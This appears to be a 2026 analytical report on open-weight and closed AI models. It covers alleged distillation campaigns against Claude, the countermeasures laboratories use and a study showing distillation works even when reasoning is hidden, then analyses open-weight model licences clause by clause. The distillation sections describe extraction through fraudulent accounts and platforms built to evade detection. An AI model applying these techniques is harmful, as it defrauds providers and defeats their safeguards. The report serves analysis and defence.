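Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. How much compute distillation saves is less clear. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, they reached scores on a mathematics test that would otherwise have taken orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the saving was only severalfold. For broad ability, Epoch AI relies on looser evidence, such as voters preferring GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. It concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold.

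The method also explains why a student tends to end up just behind its teacher. Training raises the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, and the average error is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a perfectly trained student would only match its teacher. Students are usually worse, particularly if they are smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while four of its students scored from 28.9% (1.5 billion parameters) to 72.6% (32 billion). None of the four beat R1 on any of the three tests that Epoch AI lists.

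A developer can go further by keeping only the teacher's correct answers, combining several teachers, or also training the student with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning requires the compute, practice tasks and experiments that distillation was supposed to save. The developer also has to wait until the teacher is available, and by then the teacher's developer has usually started on the next model.

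### The accusation against Moonshot

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September, Anthropic accused seven laboratories of distillation and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

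The White House accused Moonshot on 22 July, six days after K3 came out. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable for K3. Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the administration also alleged improper use of Nvidia chips and threatened sanctions, though it continued to support open-weight models in general.

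Moonshot had denied rumours of distillation the day before. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, credited K3's gains to original changes in architecture. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, responded to Kratsios' post by noting that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He added sarcastically that Moonshot must have set a world record by distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. China's commerce ministry also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

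Xia's argument is weaker than it looks. Fable 5 had recently launched when Willison (2026) discussed its safeguards on 10 June. Access resumed on 1 July after the Commerce Department's shutdown, so Moonshot had a few days in June as well as the first half of July. It also would not have needed to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch in that time, because developers normally use a teacher's outputs in fine-tuning, after the long pretraining run. Fable could therefore have influenced the last stage of K3's training, but it is very unlikely to have influenced the pretraining.

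The published evidence does not settle whether that happened. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers quickly pointed out that Kratsios gave no data outsiders could use to check his claim. The overview of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model but does not name the laboratory. This case is consistent with the accusation but does not prove it.

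Even if Moonshot did distil Fable, distillation could not explain most of K3's ability. Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that it contributed a relatively small amount at most. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 for reducing the returns on frontier models, also conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. In February, Lambert had written that constant distillation was probably a large part of why open models could keep up, but he already expected it to matter less as reinforcement learning grew.

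### Countermeasures

Closed laboratories now concentrate on protecting the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. The student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The student trained on summaries also did well, but its score of 71.8% was nearly 9 points lower.

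In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. They work at three levels:

- Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and ties it to the conversation that produced it. As Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains, if a customer changes the earlier conversation, the API returns an error or drops the reasoning. The rule covers new accounts on several models and all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
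- Classifiers, models that screen requests and responses, block attempts to get at the reasoning. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%.
- Repeated attempts lead to tighter usage limits, and customers pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

Some honest customers have to rewrite their software because of these measures, and Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. OpenAI has taken similar steps. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). O’Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going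 wrong.

The 90 to 99 percent figure measures only the data that distillers Anthropic recognises take from Claude. It doesn't cover data collected earlier. Nor does it cover traffic that has moved to another company's less protected model, which is why Anthropic is urging other developers to adopt similar defences. Above all, nobody has measured how much weaker the distillers' next models will be.

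Hiding a model's reasoning does not stop distillation. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained student models on a teacher's visible actions and left the space for reasoning empty. At test time, the students reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as teacher, and with the reasoning summaries its API returns, Qwen3-4B rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a test of carrying out tasks in everyday apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-4B is far smaller than K3 and started with very low scores, so a model near the frontier would probably gain far less.

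### Benchmark tuning and user feedback

Tuning to public benchmarks makes the gap look smaller without closing it. Daily use provides some evidence of this, in addition to the longer lags on private tests. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for their own work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to developers' ability to build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. Lambert says in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than closed American ones because they need to look close to the frontier to attract investors and users.

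Feedback from users could widen the real gap. When someone uses a coding agent such as Claude Code, the developer can see what people ask for, where the model fails and which changes people accept, and can use this data for reinforcement learning. Lambert considers learning from this feedback the first clear technical area where closed laboratories can dominate. An open developer gets no such data from people who run the weights on their own machines. The argument is plausible, but no public measurement shows how much capability a closed laboratory gains this way.

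Companies that build products on open-weight models may be able to close part of the gap. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained a Kimi K2.7 model further with reinforcement learning. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio et al., 2026) reports that the resulting model scored 42.3% on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, compared with 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code and 43.0% for GPT-5.5. The extra training closed nearly all of the 13-point gap with GPT-5.5 on that test. However, it mainly benefits Devin's customers, and such training improves on the best available open-weight models only if the company publishes the resulting weights.

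### Release decisions and funding

The gap also depends on which developers release their models. If no Chinese developer had released weights, Amazon's Ergo could have been the best open-weight model on 3 December, and the time gap would have been almost twice as long. Closed laboratories also affect the gap when they hold back a model, because nobody else can then distil it.

Companies change their minds about openness. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, when Meta's Llama led the field, but Meta's newer Muse Spark is closed. In April, Epoch AI noted that Meta planned to offer open versions of its next models "eventually" and that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek released R1, and opened ERNIE 4.5.

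Money explains much of this. An open developer can sell API access, subscriptions and support for businesses, and some now charge licence fees. But anyone can host a permissively licensed model without paying its maker. The hosting company Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. So demand for open models is strong, but part of the revenue goes to companies that didn't pay for the training. 快科技's *K3火了之后Kimi回应质疑* (2026) reports that Moonshot raised its prices with K3 and that Huang said Chinese and open models should not have to be cheap. He also promised that Moonshot would stay open. Amazon, Google and Nvidia can fund open models from their other businesses.

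Lambert predicted in mid-2026 that money would decide the race. He expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding difficulties first, perhaps before the end of the year, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. So far, K3 and K3.1 Pro support his view that these laboratories can keep pace on established benchmarks. The suspension of K3 subscriptions suggested a shortage of compute rather than a lack of customers. The new licence conditions are consistent with a need for income but don't prove financial distress. Even if funding stopped in December, the effects might not appear in the models until between March and September 2027.

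He also predicted that American open models would begin to regain ground in adoption in early 2027, which is still to come, and that changes in distillation would not determine the balance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's countermeasures are now testing the prediction about distillation, but K3.1 Pro appeared eleven days after Anthropic described its defences, too soon to show their effect. His February forecast of a steady lag of six to nine months has done less well, since after K3 he himself estimated the lag at perhaps three to five months.

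### Will the gap close or widen?

SemiAnalysis makes the best quantitative case for convergence. It finds that closed laboratories jump ahead at the start of each era, and that open-weight models then match the era's first closed model in about half the time this took in the previous era. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, but GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2, well over half of 8.5. The trend is based on three eras. Also, by the time an open-weight model matches the first closed model of an era, the closed laboratories have released better ones.

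Followers may also stay close because they can train on the outputs of each new closed model. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make this practice, called distillation, slower and more expensive but not to end it. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that the lead is shrinking because much progress now comes after a model is released, through further training or more computing time per answer. Anyone with the weights can work on those improvements.

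The main reason to expect a wider gap is compute. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to match them. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may be widening. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when China may make enough good chips of its own. Closed laboratories can also use their best models, in large numbers, to speed up their own research. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced hidden safeguards that would make the model less useful for developing competitors.

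The lag therefore seems more likely to stay at several months through 2027 than to disappear or grow to years, unless the main Chinese developers stop publishing their models' weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports similar lags on specialised tests, with autumn 2026 figures of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

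Open-weight models could be at a growing disadvantage even if the time gap stays steady. scaling01 distinguishes the usual backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. If closed models gain two points a month, open-weight models gain one, and the score gap is six points, open-weight models are three months behind by the usual measure but need six months to reach the closed models' current level.

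## What do current licences let a business do?

A business that accepts a model some months behind the best closed ones gets its own copy, and the licence determines what it may do with that copy. In 2025 licences usually allowed almost anything, because many Chinese developers followed DeepSeek-R1 in adopting MIT or Apache 2.0. In 2026 several of those developers added new conditions to the licences for their strongest models. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that Google and Meta instead moved from custom licences to Apache 2.0. Most of the new conditions apply to companies that sell access to the model itself. A business can usually still use a model for its own work for free.

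### MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the software, provided that every copy includes the copyright notice and the licence text. A company can fine-tune GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, which both have this licence, and sell the result without publishing its changes.

Apache 2.0 requires slightly more of anyone who passes the model on. They must include the licence, keep existing notices, mark the files they changed and reproduce the NOTICE file if there is one. The licence also covers patents, which MIT doesn't mention. Each contributor grants users a licence to any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues anyone claiming that the work infringes a patent loses this patent licence on the day of filing, but keeps the copyright licence. If a developer had patented its model's attention mechanism,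 for example, a business using the model under Apache 2.0 would have express permission to use the patent, whereas under MIT it would have to argue that permission to use and sell the software implies this.

The conditions in both licences apply only when a business distributes copies. A company that runs an Apache 2.0 model on its own servers and sells access to it isn't distributing copies, so it doesn't have to give its customers any notices or pay the developer. The new licences of 2026 are largely an attempt to change this.

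MIT and Apache 2.0 are licences designed for source code. In 2025 the Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW, a permissive licence that covers everything in a model release, including the architecture, weights, code, documentation and any data the developer supplies. Version 1.0 requires distributors to keep the licence and notices, ends the rights of anyone who brings a patent suit over the materials, and puts no restrictions on outputs. Version 1.1 came out on 28 May 2026. It addresses outputs explicitly, according to a post on the project's own site, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (Cross, 2026).

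The post counts 48 groups of releases under OpenMDW from 12 publishers. Thirty of the groups are Nvidia's. Nvidia has promised to use the licence for future Nemotron models, but this doesn't change the terms of older ones. Arcee's Trinity models and Poolside's Laguna 2.1 coding models use it too. The count also revealed that the page for OpenSeek-Small-v1, from the Chinese institute BAAI, has at times shown a different licence from the one in the model's licence file, so businesses should read the file rather than rely on the label.

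Businesses also need to know whether a licence restricts how they use the model's outputs. The Apache Software Foundation's draft review, *generative tooling terms reviewed* (2026), checks this for programmers who want to contribute AI-generated code to the foundation's projects. It found no such restrictions for DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8-27B. The original DeepSeek-V3 had a custom licence whose use restrictions also covered outputs.

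Under all of these licences, the developer supplies the model "as is" and doesn't promise that it works or that it infringes nobody's rights. Closed services sometimes give customers more protection. Amazon Web Services, for instance, indemnifies customers on the paid tier of its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, which means it promises to bear certain legal costs.

### Llama, Gemma and Kimi K2

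Meta's Llama Community License was the best-known custom licence before 2026. The Llama 4 version lets most companies use the model commercially for free. A company needs Meta's permission, which Meta may refuse, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Because the count is fixed at that date, the clause restricts only Meta's largest rivals at the time, and a start-up that later passes 700 million users keeps its rights.

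Companies of any size that distribute Llama or a product containing it must display "Built with Llama". If they use Llama or its outputs to train another model and distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". An acceptable use policy also bans certain uses. The Llama 4 policy denies companies based in the European Union a licence for multimodal models, a category that includes every Llama 4 model.

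The licence for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026, has none of these conditions. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI* quotes Meta's announcement that the weights are under Apache 2.0. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, welcomed the absence of commercial restrictions but noted that Meta had released only the weights.

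Google made a similar change with Gemma 4, which has the unmodified Apache 2.0 licence. Its model card still links to a prohibited use policy, but the Apache Software Foundation concludes that the policy isn't part of the licence. Gemma 1 to Gemma 3n come under the Gemma Terms of Use, which allow commercial use subject to a prohibited use policy. Anyone who passes on one of these models must bind the recipients to the same restrictions, and Google may restrict uses that it reasonably believes break the terms. Google's specialised Gemma variants remain under these older terms, so a business can't tell from the name "Gemma" alone which terms apply.

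Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) for Kimi K2 copies the MIT grant almost word for word and adds a condition about displaying the name "Kimi K2". The Apache Software Foundation found the same condition, with the version name changed, in the licence of every K2 model up to K2.7-Code. Because this includes K2.6, a company that insisted on plain MIT or Apache 2.0 in April 2026 would have had to use the slightly weaker GLM-5.1 instead.

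The K2 licence could reasonably be classed as permissive or not. ScanCode LicenseDB, a reference database of licence texts, lists it as permissive in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. The licence's condition that very large products display the model's name costs no money, though a big consumer brand might not want to advertise which model it uses.

### The Kimi K3 License, clause by clause

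With K3, Moonshot dropped the name "modified MIT". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the company credit for consistently describing the model as "open weight" and not as "open source". The licence opens with a grant like MIT's, which expressly includes running, deploying and fine-tuning the model. In the text that Moonshot AI published with the weights, five numbered sections follow:

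1. Users must keep the copyright and permission notices and obey applicable laws.
2. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it or an affiliate runs a Model as a Service business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million in any consecutive 12 months.
3. A commercial product that uses K3 must prominently display "Kimi K3" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.
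4. Sections 2 and 3 don't apply to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or its certified inference partners.
5. Moonshot gives no warranty for the model or its outputs and accepts no liability.

Section 2 defines Model as a Service as giving third parties access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with "meaningful control" over the inputs, parameters or training data. An API is one example. The definition excludes end-user products that use the model only within specific features, and services that only relay requests to a model someone else hosts.

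The section applies even if the company's hosting business doesn't involve K3, and the $20 million threshold counts the whole group's revenue from every source. A cloud company over that threshold that sells access to other models therefore needs Moonshot's agreement even to put K3 inside a translation feature. Read literally, the section would also cover a host that earned $25 million two years ago and earns $15 million now, because the phrase "any consecutive 12 months" doesn't limit how far back that period can be.

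Internal use excludes any use that makes K3, its outputs or its underlying capabilities available to third parties. Partly for this reason, the Apache Software Foundation tells contributors in its draft to ask before submitting code that K3 wrote. Most small companies don't need the internal-use exemption, because sections 2 and 3 don't apply to them anyway. For example, a small software firm that sells no access to models can publish whatever K3 writes.

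K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to the Kimi launch post, but its licence may differ from K3's. Moonshot can license each of its models differently, and it changed the terms between K2 and K3. A company that wants to host K3.1 Pro should check the licence file that comes with its weights before building anything.

### Four businesses under the K3 licence

A hosting start-up with $19 million in annual revenue and no affiliates can sell access to K3 without paying Moonshot or asking permission. But growth of a little over 5% would take it past the $20 million threshold, and the licence has no grace period, so it should start negotiating well before then. If a larger company buys it, their combined revenue could exceed the threshold on the day of the sale.

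A cloud provider with billions in revenue is over the threshold before it has any K3 customers. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) contrasts such a provider, which needs an agreement at the outset, with a start-up that can earn $19 million entirely from K3 and owe nothing. The provider can still use K3 internally or buy access from a certified partner.

A bank that runs K3 on its own machines to summarise loan files for its staff needs no agreement, however large it is. Section 4 exempts the bank, and section 2 wouldn't apply anyway because the bank doesn't sell access to models. If the bank later adds a K3 assistant to its mobile app, the use is no longer internal because the outputs reach customers. The bank still doesn't need an agreement as long as the assistant is confined to specific features, but it must display "Kimi K3" if the service passes either limit in section 3. Letters that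 K3 drafts and the bank posts to customers are a harder case, because they aren't internal use either but have no user interface on which to show the name.

An app with $25 million in monthly revenue takes in $300 million a year, far more than the amount in section 2. But if it uses K3 only for particular features, such as rewriting a paragraph, it isn't a hosting business, so it has to display the name but pays nothing. If it gets K3 through Moonshot's API or a certified partner, it doesn't have to display the name either.

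If the company also opens an API through which customers can send K3 their own prompts, it is running a Model as a Service business and needs an agreement before any commercial use of K3, including in the original app. The licence is unclear on whether a general chatbot counts as this kind of business. Its users write their own prompts, which looks like meaningful control over the inputs, but it is also an end-user product. A company with such a product should get Moonshot's answer in writing.

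### Alibaba's Qwen licences

Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, is available for download as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Its licence sets a higher revenue threshold than K3's but applies it to two kinds of business. Companies that offer model hosting or "AI Work Assistants" need a separate licence from Alibaba if their group revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve months. The name-display condition has the same limits as K3's, and internal use is exempt.

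The terms differ for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released on 26 August as an experimental preview of its next architecture. Its licence, the Qwen Community License 1.0, has no revenue threshold for either kind of business. The licence text, as posted in a discussion on the Qwen model page, defines an AI Work Assistant as an independent product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office productivity, and gives Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork as examples. The definition excludes assistants for other fields, assistants that are one feature of a product with another main purpose, and single-purpose tools such as translators.

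A two-person start-up selling a coding assistant therefore needs Alibaba's permission to build on Flash-Next, while a large retailer can use it for a shopping assistant without asking. According to Huxiu, Alibaba doesn't mind other companies building applications on Qwen, but doesn't want them to use its flagship for free to compete with Qoder. The Flash-Next licence extends that protection to a preview model and to competitors of any size.

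Alibaba has kept the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under plain Apache 2.0. It is deliberately licensing its large and small models differently, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Smaller models don't always have the more permissive licence, however. In the older Qwen2.5-Coder family, the 3-billion-parameter model is licensed for non-commercial research only, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions are under Apache 2.0.

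### MiniMax, Z.ai and Mistral

MiniMax M2.7, from April 2026, has the strictest licence among the leading Chinese language models. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* prohibits any commercial use without prior written authorisation. Authorised users must also display "Built with MiniMax M2.7". An appendix bans certain uses for everyone, including military use.

Coding is the most common use of a model like M2.7, but the licence doesn't make clear whether using it to write commercial software requires permission. The free personal uses include coding and developing applications on one's own machine, but "commercial use" covers any use primarily intended for commercial advantage. One user raised the question in a discussion titled *license*, and either answer is arguable. A freelancer who uses M2.7 to write software for a client should ask MiniMax first.

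MiniMax relaxed the terms two months later with M3. A company can use M3 commercially in a product with up to $20 million in annual revenue if the product displays "Built with MiniMax M3" and the company sends MiniMax a single notice. Above that threshold, the company needs authorisation. Huxiu points out that MiniMax, unlike Moonshot, counts only the revenue of that product or service, so a multinational can put M3 into a small product on the same terms as a start-up. Several users thanked MiniMax on its discussion page, though one complained that the definition of commercial use was still ambiguous and, read strictly, would cover almost everything.

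The licence for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 follows the MIT licence nearly word for word, apart from a clause on security review. Cornelißen, who read the file after Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, found the same definition of Model as a Service as in K3's licence, with the same two exclusions. The revenue threshold is $10 billion, 500 times K3's. A host above that threshold must pass Z.ai's security review before using the model for any commercial purpose. The clause requires Z.ai to set the review's scope and method "reasonably", but a host can't know in advance what that will mean.

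Z.ai's reason for the review seems to be security more than money. It had already delayed releasing the weights because of the model's hacking ability, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes as close to that of American models. But the review can do little to keep the model from attackers, since anybody can download it and smaller hosts need no approval. It gives Z.ai influence only over how the largest clouds offer the model.

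Brand and Lambert also note that the licence doesn't define "affiliates", although the corresponding Chinese term has a meaning in Chinese law. K3's English text doesn't define the word either, and the omission matters more there because the revenue threshold is lower. A start-up with $5 million in revenue and a large corporate shareholder can't be sure whether it must add the shareholder's revenue to its own.

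GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from the same family, has the plain MIT licence. By 2 September users had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for GLM-5.3. The licence may have helped, but Flash also has fewer than half as many parameters and is easier to run.

European developers also use thresholds. The licence for Devstral 2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, grants no rights to anyone whose company has more than $20 million in global monthly revenue, according to the Apache Software Foundation. This restriction covers internal use, so a large bank that could run K3 for free would have to negotiate with Mistral to use Devstral 2. The Devstral Small models are under Apache 2.0.

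The table sets out the main licences. "Revenue" means the whole group's annual revenue unless the entry says otherwise.

| Licence and example models | Use permitted without asking | Trigger | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT: DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3-Flash | Any | Passing on copies | Keep the notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer | Any | Passing on copies | Keep notices, mark changed files |
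| OpenMDW-1.1: Trinity, Laguna 2.1 | Any | Passing on copies | Keep notices and licence |
| Modified MIT: Kimi K2 to K2.7-Code | Any | Product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Display the model's name |
| Llama 4 Community License | Commercial use within the use policy, except by firms based in the EU | Over 700 million monthly users before release | Obtain a licence from Meta |
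| Gemma Terms of Use: Gemma 1 to 3n | Any that the use policy allows | Passing on copies | Bind recipients to the same restrictions |
| Kimi K3 License | Internal use, most products, small hosts | Hosting business with revenue over $20 million | Sign an agreement with Moonshot |
| | | Product limits as for K2 | Display "Kimi K3" |
| Qwen3.8-Max licence | Internal use, most products, smaller hosts and assistants | Hosting or work-assistant business with revenue over $50 million | Obtain a licence from Alibaba |
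| | | Product limits as for K2 | Display the model's name |
| Qwen Community License 1.0: Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Internal use, most products | Any hosting or work-assistant business | Obtain a licence from Alibaba |
| | | Product limits as for K2 | Display the model's name |
| GLM-5.3 licence | Nearly any | Hosting business with revenue over $10 billion | Pass Z.ai's security review |
| MiniMax M2.7 licence | Personal, academic and non-profit use | Any commercial use | Obtain written authorisation, display the name |
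| MiniMax M3 licence | Commercial use with a label and a notice | Product revenue over $20 million a year | Obtain authorisation |
| Devstral 2 licence | Use by smaller companies | Company revenue over $20 million a month | No rights without a separate licence |

These terms apply to the original models. They may also bind someone who starts from a fine-tuned version, depending on how each licence treats derivative models.

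### Why developers added the conditions

Interconnected argues that Moonshot is trying to collect some of the revenue hosts earn from its models without giving up the publicity open weights bring. Almost no one in the United States had heard of the company before its open models became popular with programmers, and its first Kimi model, which was closed, attracted little interest. Moonshot also needs the hosts because it is short of computing power.

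The K3 licence requires negotiation but doesn't set a price. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services, according to a Reuters report summarised by Outlook Business. The talks were at an early stage in late August, and the companies had not yet agreed on the revenue split, access to data or how to audit the number of tokens sold. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens. At that price, a 30% share would be $4.50 per million output tokens.

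Most businesses that use K3 will probably pay part of Moonshot's share indirectly. They are free to run the model themselves, but few can afford the hardware, so they will rent access to the model from a host that has to recover that share.

Some smaller deals already exist. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft announced a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot in July. Paddy Srinivasan, head of the American cloud company DigitalOcean, confirmed a commercial agreement that includes help with deployment and early access to new models. These benefits give a host some reason to sign beyond the licence itself. But a contract with a Chinese supplier also carries a legal risk that a download may not. Interconnected expects the US government to find it easier to block a business transaction than the use of a public file.

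Software companies have changed open-source licences before. MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have all done so since 2018 because cloud providers were selling hosted versions of their products. In 2018 MongoDB adopted a licence that requires anyone offering its database as a service to publish the source code of the whole service. In 2021 Elastic stopped releasing new versions of its search engine, Elasticsearch, under Apache 2.0. Amazon then developed the last Apache version into a competing product, OpenSearch.

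Model hosts can also stay with the last permissive release, but they would find it harder to keep it competitive. Amazon's programmers could improve Elasticsearch by editing its code, whereas bringing GLM-5.2 up to the level of later models requires further training, which takes data and a great deal of computing power. Old permissive weights therefore probably lose value faster than old permissive software, which gives a model developer that tightens its licence more bargaining power than a software developer that does the same.

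It is unclear how much money the conditions will bring in. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below the thresholds for K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. In China, the conditions mainly affect big platforms such as Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance. In the United States, Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and says that nearly every cloud platform reselling models exceeds it.

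DeepSeek, by contrast, published new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence on 13 August. The same day, it raised its peak API price for output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. According to leaked notes of an investor meeting cited by Huxiu, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said third parties couldn't match the company's costs. If he is right, DeepSeek can earn money from its own service without restricting other companies that host its models, although its higher price gives them more room to compete.

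Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 724 million yuan in 2025 revenue from installing models on customers' own premises. It raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and usage still grew by 400%. Its flagship models were under the MIT licence at the time, before GLM-5.3, so a permissive licence doesn't rule out a growing business.

Permissively licensed models also limit how much developers with stricter licences can demand. If Moonshot asks for too large a share, a host can instead offer DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is under the MIT licence, and owe nothing. The host's bargaining position depends on how much better Moonshot's K3 is for its customers and on whether DeepSeek keeps using the MIT licence.

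## What may a developer do with a model fine-tuned from another?

A fine-tuned model contains the base developer's work as well as the fine-tuner's, so the fine-tuner can pass on only the rights it received. If Moonshot requires large hosts of K3 to sign an agreement, a student who fine-tunes K3 can't waive that requirement by uploading the result under an MIT license. A large cloud company hosting the student's copy would still need to sign.

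Fine-tuners can usually add conditions, though. A company may sell a fine-tune of an Apache 2.0 model under a closed commercial licence, and a university may restrict one to research. Anyone who builds on a derivative model must therefore meet the fine-tuner's terms and those of every earlier model in its lineage.

All this assumes that developers own something they can license. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably doesn't protect weights or outputs, in which case open-weight licences would be much harder to enforce. A company that plans to sell a model should still follow the licence conditions, because most are easy to meet and a careful customer's lawyers will ask about them.

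### How three licences reach derivative models

The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) has the fullest definition of a derivative work. The work must be based on the original, and the changes, taken as a whole, must amount to an original work of authorship. This excludes works that "remain separable from" the original or merely link to its interfaces. The foundation wrote the definition for code, so it fits models only loosely.

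Anyone who distributes a derivative must meet the licence's usual notice conditions, but may put additional or different terms on the derivative as a whole. The licence doesn't allow use of the original developer's trademarks except to describe where the work came from. A company could therefore advertise "Acme Claims, based on Gemma 4", but might have trouble calling the product "Gemma Claims".

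Under Apache 2.0, the original developer licenses its part of a fine-tuned model directly to each user. If a company buys a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the company's rights to the Qwen part come from Alibaba, and the seller can't expand them.

Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) doesn't define derivative works, but its conditions cover any product, service or AI model that contains Llama or a derivative of it. They also apply to anyone who makes such a model "available", which probably includes selling access through an API. So a company that sells only API access to its fine-tune of Llama should display "Built with Llama", whereas Apache 2.0 would require nothing of it.

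A developer who fine-tunes Llama owns its changes, as between itself and Meta. But Meta's licence grant is non-transferable and, unlike MIT and Apache 2.0, doesn't mention sublicensing, so the developer has no evident right to offer the Llama part of its model under MIT. Under Meta's terms, anyone who uses any portion of Llama agrees to the licence, including people who download a derivative and never visit Meta's site. Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers have valid contracts with many such users.

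Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 License also uses "derivative works" without defining it. It permits sublicensing, but its requirement that large hosts reach an agreement with Moonshot and its rule on displaying the name both apply to derivatives. If a three-person company fine-tunes K3 for legal research and publishes the weights, it owes Moonshot nothing, but a cloud provider with $1 billion in revenue needs Moonshot's agreement to host the legal model, even if the provider has never used the original.

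The exemption for internal use mentions only "the Software". Read literally, it would let a cloud provider run K3 for its own staff without an agreement, but not its own fine-tune of K3. Moonshot probably didn't intend this, since the licence expressly permits fine-tuning, but a provider should ask Moonshot.

### Fine-tunes, adapters, quantised copies and merges

The table shows what someone who publishes a modified model has to do under each licence.

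| What the developer publishes | Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
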